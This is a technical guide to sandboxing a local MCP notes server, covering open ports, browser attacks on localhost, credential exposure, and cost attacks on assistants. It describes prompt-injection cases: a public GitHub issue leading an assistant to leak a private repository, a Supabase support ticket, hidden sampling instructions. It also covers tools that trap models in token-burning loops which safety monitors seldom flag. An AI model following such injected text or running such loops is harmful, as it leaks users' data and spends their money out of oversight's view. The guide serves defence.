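A list that covers the whole session narrows this gap. Copilot's host rules also apply to the assistant's built-in web requests when these go through the proxy. But a shared list has to include every domain that any tool in the session needs, and the notes server can then connect to all of them. VS Code's per-server list can be much shorter, but it doesn't restrict the other tools. For a server that reads private notes, the per-server list is the better starting point, with approval prompts kept on for any tool that can send data out.

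### Who can connect to an open port

A stdio server has no port, and only the application that started it can send it messages. Other servers use HTTP and listen on a port so that several applications can share one running copy. A careful author makes the server listen only on the loopback address, `127.0.0.1` or `localhost`, which other machines can't reach. Every program on the same computer can still connect, and if the server doesn't check who is calling, any of them can use its tools. These calls bypass the assistant application, so its approval prompt doesn't appear.

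Koi showed that browser extensions can do this too. Its undated report probably comes from around March 2025, when MCP replaced the type of HTTP connection it describes. Koi's monitoring had flagged a Chrome extension that was sending messages to an MCP server on a `localhost` port, though the extension showed no sign of malice. Koi then built its own extension and installed a file-access server from the catalogue MCP.so. The extension connected to port 3001, asked for a session, listed the server's tools and called them without a password. It also worked with a server for the messaging service Slack.

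Koi called this a complete escape from Chrome's sandbox. That is a fair description for the file server, since an extension can't normally read the user's files, but the extension gained access only to what the server's tools offered. If a notes server had been running on an open port, the extension could have searched and read the notes.

Web pages have reached local ports as well. MCP Inspector, a developer tool for testing servers, shows a page in the browser while a proxy on the developer's computer starts the server under test. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025), versions before 0.14.1 had no authentication between the two, so anyone who could send the proxy a request could make it run a command. Lumelsky's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector* (27 June 2025) reported that an attacker could exploit the flaw through a malicious website. The flaw received a severity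 score of 9.4 out of 10. Recorded Future's *Anthropic MCP Inspector* outlines an attack in which a script on the malicious page sends a request to port 6277 at `0.0.0.0`, an address that some systems route back to the same computer.

Browsers normally prevent a page from reading replies from a different site, but this attack didn't need the reply, because the request itself started the command. An attacker who also wants to read replies can use DNS rebinding, which means changing the IP address behind a domain name after the browser has loaded a page from it. The page loads from the attacker's public address, but when its script makes another request to the same name, the request goes to `127.0.0.1`. Because the domain name hasn't changed, the browser treats the local server as the same site and lets the script read its replies. Oligo Security, where Lumelsky works, showed that DNS rebinding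 worked against the Inspector too.

A researcher reported the flaw on 26 March 2025, according to SOCRadar, and the maintainers fixed it by 13 June. Version 0.14.1 requires a session token, a secret that the page must include in its requests, and checks the `Host` and `Origin` headers that browsers send. The `Host` header contains the domain name the browser requested, which during DNS rebinding is the attacker's domain. The `Origin` header names the site whose script made the request. A local server that listens on a port needs the same checks.

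The Inspector also shows how a port can undo the advantage of stdio. The MCP project considers stdio itself safe but warns about proxies that start stdio servers on request, because an attacker who can use the proxy can choose the command it runs.

### What browsers have changed since

In June 2025, researchers revealed that tracking scripts from Meta and Yandex had used `localhost` to follow millions of Android users across websites, as FOSDEM's *Cleaning Up Local Mess* recounts. That month, Google announced that Chrome would ask users before letting a public website connect to their local network or their own computer.

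The prompt became standard in Chrome 142 in autumn 2025, and Chrome 145 split it into separate permissions for the local network and for the user's own computer, according to the *Intent to Extend Experiment* from Chromium, the open-source project on which Chrome is based. The prompt did not yet cover WebSockets, connections that stay open so that both sides can send messages. Chromium planned to add them in Chrome 144 but delayed the change to 147, and its *Intent to Ship* (2026) confirmed that WebSockets would start to trigger the prompt.

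The draft standard also deals with DNS rebinding. It requires the browser to check the IP address it has actually connected to and to repeat the check for each new connection, so changing the address behind a name no longer avoids the prompt.

Microsoft's Edge has had the restrictions since version 143. Firefox introduced them gradually from version 151 and turned them on for all users in version 153, released on 21 July 2026, according to Mozilla's *Firefox Release Notes* (2026). Firefox 154 extended them to WebSockets, according to Linuxiac's *Firefox 154 Adds WebSocket Local Network Protection and New AI Controls*. Safari appears to have no such prompt. In *Prevent websites from talking to loopback interface (127.0.0.1, localhost)*, Proskuryakov (2018) asked the developers of WebKit, Safari's engine, to block these connections, and the request was still open in August 2026.

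Chrome's permission does not stop extensions like Koi's. Aronovich (2025) complained in a November post to Chromium's mailing list, *Local network access restrictions*, that Chrome had blocked an extension's request to the same computer. Patrick Kettner of the Chrome extensions team replied that the restrictions don't affect extensions with the correct host permissions, which list the sites an extension may contact. He said the blocking was a bug that Chromium had just fixed. Edge has the same exemption, and Microsoft said in March 2026 that it had no plans to end it. Google's change log for extension developers lists no new limit through Chrome 153.

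Koi said that its extension needed no special permissions. That may no longer be true if Chrome now blocks extensions without host permissions from connecting to `localhost`. The change would make little difference to many users, because extensions often ask for access to all websites, which includes `localhost`.

Web pages can still reach local services in some cases. Chromium describes its restrictions as also covering requests from a local website, such as a company intranet, to the user's computer, but WICG and Microsoft say that browsers don't enforce this yet. The sign-in page of a hotel's Wi-Fi network might therefore still reach a local port without a prompt. A user can also grant the permission for a good reason, and the standard lets browsers extend it to every local service. WICG warns that makers of local services must still build their own defences.

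### Choosing stdio, a Unix socket or a port with a token

The MCP project recommends stdio for local servers. If a server uses HTTP instead, the project suggests requiring a token or using a Unix socket, a special file through which programs on the same computer exchange data.

| Connection | Who can connect | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| stdio | The application that started the server | No port and no secret to protect | Each application starts its own copy |
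| Unix socket | Programs under the accounts that the file's permissions allow | Several applications can share a server, and web pages can't open it | Not every application supports it |
| Port with a token | Any program that has the token | Several applications can share a server, even from inside containers | Other programs may find the token, and the server must check it correctly |

Neither a socket nor a token protects a server from malware running under the owner's account, because the malware can open the same socket and may be able to read the token from a configuration file. For example, the Summarize extension's companion program listens on a loopback port and requires a token, and the extension reaches it through Chrome's native messaging instead of connecting directly. Summarize's developers acknowledge that the companion still can't identify the calling program through the operating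 system.

A port with a token makes sense when several applications need to share a server that is slow to start or holds a large index. Otherwise stdio is the better choice, including for the notes server.

### Settings for the notes server

The VS Code configuration given earlier already uses stdio and permits only api.notes.example. The Docker entry limits files but not the network, so a container started that way can still reach the internet and usually the local network. For an owner who can do without `sync_notes`, this version cuts the container off completely:

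```json
"command": "docker",
"args": [
  "run", "-i", "--rm",
  "--network", "none",
  "-v", "/Users/sam/Notes:/notes:ro",
  "notes-search:1.4.2", "/notes"
]
```

Searching and reading still work, because stdio doesn't use the network. The entry also leaves out the API key, which only `sync_notes` needs, although some servers won't start without a key. If the package has a separate command for downloading notes, the owner can run it on a schedule, outside the assistant.

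To check whether the server opens a port, the owner can run `lsof -nP -iTCP -sTCP:LISTEN` on a Mac or Linux, or `netstat -ano` on Windows, before and after starting it. A new listener at `127.0.0.1` accepts connections from the same computer. One at `*` or `0.0.0.0` may also accept connections from other machines, which is how attackers on the same network could reach mcp-atlassian.

A blocked connection seldom looks like one. If the owner asks the assistant to sync notes with the network off, the result that the model receives might contain:

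```json
{
  "content": [
    {
      "type": "text",
      "text": "Sync failed: getaddrinfo EAI_AGAIN api.notes.example"
    }
  ],
  "isError": true
}
```

`EAI_AGAIN` means that the program couldn't look up the domain name. The message doesn't mention a sandbox, so the assistant may tell the owner that the notes service is down. With a proxy, the error is more likely to be a refused request, and the server's log may include the domain.

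Copilot's command-line tool is more explicit about the shell commands it blocks. By default, it shows the command and offers to retry it with broader access or to turn off the sandbox for the rest of the session. If the owner recognises the blocked domain, adding it to the list of allowed domains is safer than either option because the other limits stay in place. An administrator can disable the retry option.

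Some blocked connections cause no visible error. If the notes package also tried to send usage statistics to another domain and its code ignored the failure, searches would work as usual and only a network log would show the attempt.

The owner can test the domain list in VS Code the same way as the file rules, with `command` set to `curl` and `args` to `["-sS", "https://example.com"]`. If the list works, the output should show a connection error rather than the text of a web page.

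## Limiting the credentials it can use

File and network limits protect the laptop and the files on it. A credential, such as an API key, a password or a login cookie, gives access to accounts and machines elsewhere. The owner meant to give the notes server one credential, the API key for the notes service, but an unrestricted server can use any of these:

- keys that the assistant application hands to it, in the launch command or in environment variables;
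- keys that it can read from the owner's files;
- keys that it can use without reading them, because another program holds the key and acts for any program that asks.

People easily overlook the keys that other programs hold. An SSH agent, for example, runs in the background and keeps unlocked SSH keys in memory. To log in to another machine, a program connects to the agent's socket, and the agent signs the login request. The notes server could log in to the owner's other machines this way without opening the key file. If the laptop has Docker, Docker's control socket would let the server read every key in the home folder. The server could also try to read passwords from the keychain, the operating system's encrypted password store, which macOS unlocks when the owner signs in. macOS usually prompts the owner before a program reads an item that another program saved. On most Linux desktops,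 any program in the session can read the unlocked store.

### Counting the notes server's credentials

Suppose the laptop also has Docker, and the owner uses Cursor, whose configuration file holds a key for a web search service. The table counts what the notes server could use under the original `npx` entry, the VS Code sandbox configuration, and the Docker entry with no network access or API key.

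| | Original entry | VS Code sandbox | Docker, no network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys it receives | 1 (notes API key) | 1 (notes API key) | 0 |
| Keys it can read | 4 (SSH key, cloud login, browser cookies, Cursor's search key) | 1 (Cursor's search key) | 0 |
| Keys it can use without reading | 3 (SSH agent, Docker socket, keychain) | 0, if a test confirms it | 0 |
| Total | 8 | 2 | 0 |

The SSH key accounts for two of the eight, since the server could copy the key file or use the key through the SSH agent. A passphrase on the file would make the copy useless, but the agent already holds the unlocked key. Blocking access to the `.ssh` folder alone therefore keeps the server from copying the key but not from using it.

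In the VS Code sandbox, the server can read Cursor's search key but can't connect to the search service, because the domain list permits only api.notes.example. It could still leak the key through the notes service or the model. The zero for agents, sockets and keychains is an expectation, because Microsoft's configuration reference has rules only for files and domains. A sandbox that refuses every connection except to its proxy should block access to the agent and Docker, and blocking access to the `Library` folder should keep the server from reading the keychain's file.

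The zero in the Docker entry excludes credentials stored in the notes. Many people paste passwords into their notes, so it is worth searching the folder for "password" before connecting any server to it.

Developers' machines often hold far more than eight credentials. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), from GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, analysed data collected by a software supply chain attack called Shai-Hulud 2. The report found more than 10 credentials on 44% of the compromised machines and over 100 on 5%. However, 59% of the machines were automated build systems, which tend to hold many credentials, so a typical laptop probably has fewer.

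### How a stdio server gets its key

Most stdio servers, like the notes server, read their key from an environment variable. Some take it as a command-line argument instead, which is less secure because other programs can usually see a process's arguments in the process list.

MCP has detailed rules for OAuth, a standard that lets a program use an account without knowing its password. The user signs in through a browser, and the service gives the program a token. But Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) applies these rules only to HTTP connections. Servers that use stdio "should not" follow them and should instead take their credentials from the environment.

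Two connections are involved, one from the application to the server and one from the server to the online service. MCP's OAuth rules govern the first. Over HTTP, anybody might send the server a request, so it needs a token to determine whether to answer. Over stdio, only the application that started the server can send it messages, so a token would add little. The notes key belongs to the second connection, from the server to api.notes.example, and MCP leaves authentication there to the server's author. The author could have the server open a browser and sign in to the notes service through OAuth, but few do.

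If the notes service runs its own remote MCP server, the owner could use that without giving local code a key. The assistant application would sign in through the browser, keep the token, and send it only to the notes service. Trend Micro's *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials* describes passing credentials through the application as the safest method in theory, if developers implement it correctly. The owner could no longer search notes that exist only on the laptop. A remote token may also be long-lived. The NSA pointed out in May 2026 that MCP recommended token expiry and replacement in some drafts but did not require them.

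### Which environment variables the official libraries pass on

A child process normally inherits all of its parent's environment variables. If the owner has set `AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY` in a terminal and starts an assistant there, the assistant inherits the key and could pass it to every server it starts. The official MCP libraries don't follow this default.

| Library | Variables a server gets by default |
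|---|---|
| Python | A short list that the developers consider safe, plus those in the configuration entry |
| TypeScript, version 2 | The same kind of short list, if the application specifies no others |
| C# | Everything the application has |

On macOS and Linux, the environment variables a server inherits by default from the TypeScript client are `HOME`, `LOGNAME`, `PATH`, `SHELL`, `TERM` and `USER`, according to the copy of the source code in Glama's *Codebase MCP*. The Windows list is longer and similarly harmless. Model Context Protocol's *client/stdio* documents the TypeScript default, and according to the project's debugging guide, stdio servers inherit "only a limited subset" of variables.

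That isn't true of servers started with the C# library's default settings. Model Context Protocol's *Transports*, part of that library's documentation, warns that the server automatically receives AWS, GitHub and OpenAI keys, and shows developers how to switch to the short list. Some servers won't work without other variables, such as the proxy settings that many companies use, so developers who switch have to add those by name.

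The short list of environment variables prevents accidental leaks but does little against a malicious server. `HOME` gives the server the location of the folder where other programs keep their keys. The list omits `SSH_AUTH_SOCK`, which holds the path to the SSH agent's socket, but an unsandboxed server can usually find the socket by searching the system's temporary folders. On Linux, it can also read the environment of the user's other processes, including the assistant's.

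An assistant application may use none of these libraries or may override their defaults, so the owner should check which environment variables the server receives. Setting `command` to `bash` and `args` to `["-c", "compgen -e >&2"]` for one launch writes the variables' names, but not their values, to the server's log. The list includes a few that Bash adds, such as `SHLVL`. The owner should find out why the server receives any variable whose name contains `KEY`, `TOKEN` or `SECRET`.

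### How people store the keys

In April 2025, the security company Trail of Bits reported in *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* that many MCP tools stored long-lived keys as plain text, often in files that any account on the computer could read. On a Mac, any account could read Claude Desktop's configuration file. Any account could also read the conversation logs of Cursor and Windsurf, which would contain any key a user had typed into the chat. A community-made server for the design tool Figma saved its token in a file that, on some systems, other accounts could change. An attacker could replace the token with their own, and the victim would unknowingly save new designs to the attacker's account.

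For Claude Desktop, macOS reduced the danger from other accounts because it normally lets only the owner open the `Library` folder, where the file is. Programs running under the same account were a bigger problem, and stricter file permissions don't stop them. These applications have changed a great deal since then, so the findings are best treated as history. The owner can check the file's current permissions with `ls -l` and restrict access with `chmod 600`.

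A survey from later in 2025 covers many more servers. Skverer (2025), in *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, collected 5,205 GitHub repositories and had a language model read their README files, the introductory pages that explain how to set up each project. It produced these estimates:

| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Servers that need credentials | 88% |
| Servers that use static API keys or personal access tokens | 53% |
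| Servers that use OAuth | 8.5% |
| Servers that mention credentials of an unclear type | 26.4% |
| API keys that servers take from environment variables | 79% |

Among the servers whose type of credential was clear, about 86% used static keys, which work until somebody replaces them. About 30% of the repositories in the sample did not contain a real server, which leaves fewer than 4,000. Skverer also favoured popular projects, and the survey doesn't separate local servers from remote ones. The company behind the survey, Astrix Security, sells tools for managing such keys. Still, the gap between 53% and 8.5% is too wide for these problems to account for.

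Static keys also end up in public. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub in 2025, and 8.8% of them (about 2,100) still worked when found, according to Passwork's *The state of secrets sprawl in 2026* (2026), a summary of GitGuardian's report. The report gives no total number of configuration files, so these figures don't show how common the mistake is. Part of the cause, as GitGuardian points out, is that server documentation often includes instructions to put keys directly in the file, which developers then publish with their project. A leaked key can remain useful for years. Of the leaked secrets that worked in 2022, 64% still worked in January 2026.

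Some applications let a shared configuration file refer to a variable instead of containing the key. In Claude Code, for example, the shared file can contain `${NOTES_API_KEY}`, and each developer sets the value on their own machine. Many people put the value in a plain-text file that their terminal reads at startup. Users can also add a key with `claude mcp add --env KEY=value`, but a key typed into a terminal usually stays in the command history, which the VS Code sandbox configuration leaves readable.

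### Four ways to protect a key

| Method | What a malicious server can still do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted input | Copy the key | Doesn't work in VS Code's Copilot sessions |
| System keychain | Copy the key | Needs a launch script or support from the server's author |
| Short-lived, narrow token | Copy the token and use it until it expires, within its permissions | The service has to offer one |
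| Broker | Use the key while it runs, within the broker's rules | Another program to set up and protect |

**Prompted input.** The VS Code configuration for the notes server already uses this method. VS Code asks for the key once and stores it securely, which protects it from backups, accidental publication and other programs that read configuration files. However, servers that use prompted input can't start in Copilot harness sessions, even if the user has already typed the key into a Local session. Once Microsoft removes the Local harness, owners who depend on prompted input will probably need another method. Microsoft suggests variable references, or OAuth where the server supports it.

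**The system keychain.** Trail of Bits recommends that server authors store keys through the operating system's own encrypted storage. If an author hasn't done so, the owner of a Mac can save the key with `security add-generic-password -s notes-api -a sam -w`, which prompts for it, and fetch it at launch:

```json
"command": "sh",
"args": [
  "-c",
  "NOTES_API_KEY=$(security find-generic-password -s notes-api -w) exec node /Users/sam/mcp-notes/node_modules/@example/notes-search/index.js /Users/sam/Notes"
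]
```

The key is then encrypted on disk, but any program under the owner's account can usually run the same `security` command and read the key without a prompt. Adding `-T ""` before the final `-w` when saving the key should make macOS ask each time, which means a dialog at every launch. The script won't work inside the VS Code sandbox if the rules block access to `Library`. It also starts a shell, which is normally a warning sign in a configuration entry, so the owner should record the reason in the list of installed servers.

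Companies can keep keys in a central vault instead. Astrix's MCP Secret Wrapper program fetches a key from Amazon's vault service and starts the server with the key in its environment. Skverer's claim that this leaves no exposed secrets on the machine is true of the configuration file, but the server still receives the key and can send it elsewhere. The machine also needs a way to sign in to the vault, which a malicious server might be able to use too.

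**Short-lived, narrow tokens** limit the damage after a theft. If the notes service issues a token that can only download notes and expires after a day, a thief can download notes for at most a day, whereas a static key with full access might work for years. Many services offer only static keys, though. When a service does issue short-lived tokens, the tool server often also holds a refresh token, a longer-lived credential for obtaining new ones, and a thief who copies it can keep getting new tokens.

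**A broker.** With a broker, the server never has the key. A separate program holds it and adds it to the server's requests:

1. The notes server sends a request for new notes to the broker, without a key.
2. The broker checks the request against its rules, for example that it only downloads.
3. The broker adds the API key and forwards the request to api.notes.example.
4. The broker returns the reply to the server.

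If the sandbox lets the server connect only to the broker, the broker also closes a gap in the domain list. Without it, the server could upload a stolen file to an allowed domain, such as api.notes.example, using an API key hidden in its code. The broker would either refuse the upload or replace that key with the owner's.

The owner has to run the broker under another account or in a container, since a server with user privileges could otherwise read the key from the broker's files. The server must also have a setting for the address it contacts. Other local programs may also be able to use the broker unless it checks who is calling, as with any open port. For one notes server, this is probably more work than it is worth, and a read-only key gives most of the benefit. A company with dozens of servers and powerful keys has more reason to use a broker.

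An SSH agent is a broker for SSH keys. It prevents a program from copying the key, but by default it signs every request from the owner's account, so a program running under that account can use the key almost as freely as if it had a copy. A broker helps most when its rules are narrower than the key's own permissions.

### How an honest server can misuse a broad token

In the NSA's example of the GitHub MCP server, blanket access to a user's repositories let malicious tools publish private content. The same thing can happen even if the server is not malicious. Suppose a user asks the assistant to summarise new issues (bug reports and other messages that anyone can post) in a public repository, and a stranger has posted one with instructions for AI assistants. The model reads the issue, uses the server to open a private repository, and posts its contents in the public one. GitHub receives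 valid requests with the user's own token. A sandbox would not block this, because the server opens no forbidden file and connects only to GitHub. Keeping the token in a keychain or behind a simple broker would not help either.

This is a case of the confused deputy problem, in which an attacker tricks a program that has more authority than the attacker into using that authority on the attacker's behalf. Schneider, in *Why MCP security is different*, attributes the problem to MCP not telling a server which user made a request. That explains the risk for a server with many users. On a laptop with one user, the name would make no difference, because the request does come from that user's assistant. The server would need to know whether the user or the stranger's text prompted the request, and the model can't reliably tell the two apart. (The Model Context Protocol project's security guide uses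 the term for a narrower attack on proxy servers that use OAuth to connect to another company's service.)

Databases have the same weakness. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, describes a demonstration with Supabase, a database service, in which text in a support ticket could lead assistants such as Cursor to expose private tables. The server had direct access to the database and more permissions than it needed. The group also warns that some developers make their tools too powerful because they assume the model will call them safely.

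The best remedy is a narrower token. GitHub offers tokens that cover only chosen repositories and expire on a set date. With a token for the public repository alone, the server in the example could not have opened anything private. Users who need both kinds of repository may add the server twice, with one token for each. If both copies run in the same session, this is as dangerous as using one broad token, because the model can read through one copy and publish through the other. Separate sessions avoid this, as long as the session with private access has no tool that can publish or send anything.

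### Settings for the notes server

If the notes service offers a read-only key, the owner should use it, so that a malicious server or a thief can't use the key to change or delete notes in the cloud account. `sync_notes` only downloads, so it would still work. If the service offers only full-access keys, the owner can leave the key out, as in the Docker entry without a network.

The VS Code configuration should also close the files where other assistants keep their keys, along with the terminal's history and startup file. The shared list at the bottom of `mcp.json` then becomes:

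```json
"denyRead": [
  "/Users/sam/.ssh",
  "/Users/sam/.aws",
  "/Users/sam/.config",
  "/Users/sam/.npmrc",
  "/Users/sam/.cursor",
  "/Users/sam/.codeium",
  "/Users/sam/.copilot",
  "/Users/sam/.claude.json",
  "/Users/sam/.docker",
  "/Users/sam/.zsh_history",
  "/Users/sam/.zshrc"
]
```

The tool server can no longer reach Cursor's search key, so it can use one credential instead of two. The owner has to add a line for each new assistant or command-line tool that stores a key somewhere else.

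To test whether the server can use the SSH agent, the owner runs `echo $SSH_AUTH_SOCK` in a terminal, adds that value to the server's `env` under the same name, and temporarily sets `command` to `ssh-add` and `args` to `["-l"]`. Without the `env` line, the test could fail simply because the program doesn't have the agent's address. The log should show a connection error. If it lists a key instead, the server can use the agent. The owner can then remove all keys from the agent with `ssh-add -D`, or load keys for an hour at a time with `ssh-add -t 1h`.

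For Docker, `command` is `docker` and `args` is `["-H", "unix:///var/run/docker.sock", "ps"]`. If `docker context ls` prints a different socket address, that address replaces the one in `args`. A list of containers, even an empty one, means the sandbox doesn't block Docker, so the server could use Docker to get around the file rules. The owner should then quit Docker whenever the notes server is running, or run the server in a container.

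## Limiting its use of the assistant's context, model calls and tool calls

The limits so far confine the notes server's process but do not restrict how much of the assistant's capacity the server can use. That capacity, the tool budget, consists of context (the text a model can take in with one request), model calls (the requests the application sends to the model) and tool calls. The owner either pays for model calls directly or uses up a subscription's quota.

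Providers measure text in tokens, which are chunks of about three-quarters of an English word and are unrelated to access tokens. A server's tool definitions and results take up context. The server can also use model calls through sampling, and the wording of its results can lead the model to make more tool calls. Each extra round of tool calls normally adds another model call.

### What tool definitions cost

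A language model retains nothing between requests, so the application has to send the tool definitions every time, as *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) explains. Anthropic charges for them as ordinary input. If an owner connects five servers with 20 tools each, and each definition takes 200 tokens, the definitions add 5 × 20 × 200 = 20,000 tokens to every request. One question often takes several requests. The boiler question needs at least three if the model searches, reads a note and then answers. A session can easily reach 30 requests, by which point the model has processed 600,000 tokens of definitions, even if it never called any of the tools.

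*Tool Attention Is All You Need* (2026) draws on three public audits and puts the tool definitions of a file server with 8 to 12 tools at about 1,500 tokens and those of a Slack server at about 2,000. The definitions for GitHub's full server, which has 93 tools, take about 55,000 tokens, or nearly 600 per tool.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model's price as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Prompt caching, in which the provider stores the processed beginning of a request and reuses it, cuts the price of repeated input to $0.20 per million tokens. Storing the text costs extra. In its price list for an older model, Opus 4.8, Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes and twice the normal price to store it for an hour. The table assumes that the 1.25 rate also applies to Fable 5.2 and that no pause is long enough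 for the stored text to expire.

| Connected servers | Tokens per request | Tokens over 30 requests | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes server alone (3 tools at 200 tokens) | 600 | 18,000 | $0.14 | $0.01 |
| Files, Git, web search and Slack | 7,700 | 231,000 | $1.85 | $0.12 |
| Five servers with 20 tools each | 20,000 | 600,000 | $4.80 | $0.32 |
| GitHub, all 93 tools | 55,000 | 1,650,000 | $13.20 | $0.87 |

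Caching works only while the beginning of the request, which usually contains the definitions, stays the same. If a server reorders or rewrites its definitions and the application reloads them, the provider has to process them again, along with the conversation that follows. For this reason, servers "should" list their tools in a consistent order under the July 2026 revision of MCP, according to the protocol's list of changes. If the definitions changed before every request, the five servers would cost $6.00, more than without caching. Developers can check for this in the usage figures that Anthropic returns with each reply, where `cache_read_input_tokens` should cover at least the definitions from the second request on.

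But caching does not free any context. GitHub's definitions fill 27.5% of a 200,000-token window, or 5.5% of a million-token window. *Tool Attention Is All You Need* cites studies in which models began to invent tool inputs and confuse one tool's inputs with another's once the window was more than about 70% full.

Some published comparisons suggest that MCP uses far more tokens than this. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* traces the most widely circulated figure, that MCP servers use 35 times as many tokens as equivalent command-line tools, to a single practitioner's benchmark. Two other practitioners found a smaller gap and attributed it to the number of tools and calls. Owners will learn more from measuring their own setups than from these comparisons.

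### How a server could spend the owner's model calls

Sampling reverses the usual direction of requests. The server sends a prompt to the application, which runs it on the owner's model and returns the answer. The application is meant to show the user both the prompt and the answer, and to let the user change or refuse either.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested an application that does this poorly. The team built a malicious server with a code-summarising tool and connected it to an unnamed AI code editor. Each time the user asked for a summary, the server added a hidden instruction to the prompt it sent for sampling.

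| Hidden instruction | What the user saw | What the server used |
|---|---|---|
| Write a story after the summary | Only the summary | About 1,000 extra words of output, on the user's account |
| Put a lasting instruction in the reply | The summary, then later answers in pirate speak | Context for the rest of the conversation; Unit 42 gives no cost |
| Save the reply with a `writeFile` tool | The summary, with a mention of the file buried in it | One tool call, which created a file on the user's disk |

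The story stayed hidden because the editor condensed the tool's output before displaying it. The user would have found it only by opening the server's console log. Unit 42 notes that other applications might show the full reply or warn about it.

The amounts were small. A thousand words is about 1,300 tokens, which would cost around five cents at Fable 5.2's output price. A server would have to do this a thousand times to cost the owner about $50, so an application could remove most of the financial risk by limiting the number of sampling requests. The third demonstration matters less for an ordinary local server, which can write files without a model's help, than for a sandboxed one, since the model might have another server's file tool available.

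### Why MCP deprecated sampling, and where the cost goes

*Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging* (Van Gent, 2026), the proposal that the project adopted, gives mostly practical reasons for deprecating sampling. To support sampling properly, an application needs approval prompts, a way to choose the model, security checks and support for tool calls within the sampled request. Few applications had built all this since the feature appeared in November 2024. The proposal also describes sampling as the most security-sensitive of the three features it deprecates, because servers can use it for prompt injection and data theft. *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026) adds that sampling made servers depend on the application's model, which complicated the question of who trusts whom.

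The project now advises server authors to call a model provider directly. If the notes server's author adds a tool that summarises notes this way, either the author pays for the model and the owner's notes pass through the author's account with the provider, or the owner supplies a key. Supplying a key gives the server another credential to protect and adds the provider's domain to its network list, so the server can send the notes to one more place.

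The assistant application no longer sees these requests, so it can't show the prompt, count the tokens or stop after a certain number. A server could add Unit 42's hidden story just as easily, and the user would have no console log of a sampled reply to find it in. The owner's best protection is a separate key for the server with a low spending limit at the provider. The change does help owners who never give the server a key, because the server can no longer use their quota through sampling.

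Sampling will remain in use for some time because Model Context Protocol's lifecycle policy keeps a deprecated feature in the specification for at least twelve months after the revision that deprecates it. The earliest removal date is therefore normally 28 July 2027. The policy allows a shorter period, of at least ninety days, if there is a published security advisory or a documented attack and no other fix. The maintainers also have to decide on any removal.

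A server on the new version can still use sampling. The old request fails because servers can no longer send requests, but a server can ask for model output in an unfinished tool result. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features*, part of the documentation for the official Python library, suggests this as a replacement for the old method, although the project's list of changes directs authors to model providers. To rule sampling out, an administrator has to turn it off in the application or choose an application that doesn't support it.

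### Servers that lengthen the chain of calls

A server can use up model calls even without sampling. After each tool call the model reads the result and decides what to do next, so the server can lead it to make another call by reporting that the work is unfinished. *MCP-38* lists this kind of attack as "denial of wallet", and several research groups measured it in 2026.

In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) changed only the text that servers show the model. In the notes example, `search_notes` would reply that part one of the search was complete and that the next call had to include a part number and a long list of numbers, written out in full. If the model shortened the list, the server would reject the call and tell the model to try again. After the last part, the server would return the real search results. The owner would get a correct answer, but the model would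 have written tens of thousands of unnecessary tokens.

Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) used even simpler tools in *Overthinking Loops in Agents*. Some repeated text, some added side tasks, and others led the model through stages such as analysis, validation and refinement, with the last stage sending it back to the first. The researchers added 14 of these tools to the 44 in a realistic setup of Qwen Code, a coding assistant, and ran it on seven programming problems. With the MiniMax-M2 model, average token use rose from 45,900 to 6.5 million, and average run time from 82 seconds to almost 38 minutes. The researchers had to stop some runs that never finished.

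In *A2M*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model repeatedly rewrite a malicious tool, using records of how the assistant responded to earlier versions. They tuned the attack on GLM-4.6, then tried it unchanged on four other models.

In the fourth experiment, the extra token use came from results that stayed in the conversation. If every result has *T* tokens and the application makes *N* model calls, with one tool call between each pair, the model processes *T* × *N*(*N* − 1)/2 tokens of results in total, because each result is processed again in every later call. Thirty model calls with 2,000-token results add up to 870,000 tokens, more than the definitions of all five servers in the earlier example. In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) built tools that returned padded results along with a plausible reason to call again.

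| Experiment | Models | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Six, including Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large | 65 to 658 times the output tokens |
| Lee and colleagues, Qwen Code | Five, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and MiniMax-M2 | 5.5 to 142 times the total tokens |
| Lee and colleagues, general-purpose agent | Six | Up to 14.6 times the total tokens |
| Li and colleagues, tuned on the model | GLM-4.6 | 32.4 times the cost |
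| Li and colleagues, not tuned on the model | Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2 and GPT-5 | 2.0 to 3.4 times the cost |
| Zhang and colleagues | Six model families, including GPT-4o | Up to $3.40 a session, against at most $0.025 normally |

The multiples are not comparable with one another. The largest, 658, is so high partly because Mistral Large normally wrote only 87 tokens per question. Zhang and colleagues also report a figure of 14,293, but it compares a session's total input with its first request, not with a normal session.

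The financial damage per question is modest. In one of Zhou's tests, the output of Llama 3.3 70B rose from 260 to 81,830 tokens per question. At Fable 5.2's prices, that would raise the output cost from one cent to $3.27. Caching would not reduce this cost, because it applies only to input. The danger is greater for an assistant that runs unattended or for a company with thousands of users.

All these models are at least a generation old, and none of the experiments included Fable 5.2 or GPT-6. The results for GPT-5 suggest some improvement. It called the malicious tool in 76% of the cost-attack tasks, about as often as GLM-4.6, but its costs only doubled. However, the attackers had not tuned the tool for GPT-5, so the smaller increase may be due more to the lack of tuning than to the model.

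The attacks are hard to detect from the outcome. In Zhou's test, Llama completed 96.2% of the tasks under attack and 98.1% without it. Two safety models that reviewed the whole exchange, and a prompt that told the model to check its own behaviour, flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks. Lee and colleagues tried a method that makes models reason more briefly, but token use still rose by as much as 15 times because the method shortens each step but doesn't reduce the number of steps. An owner who approves every call would probably notice a search that needed six approvals. VS Code's per-server sandbox removes this check by approving calls automatically.

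### Why an administrator may not get a security warning

The MCP project treats a crash over stdio as an ordinary bug, and it treats a server that hangs the application or exhausts its resources the same way. It tells people to report such flaws in its official libraries as ordinary issues, not through a security advisory, unless someone can also reach them over a remote connection.

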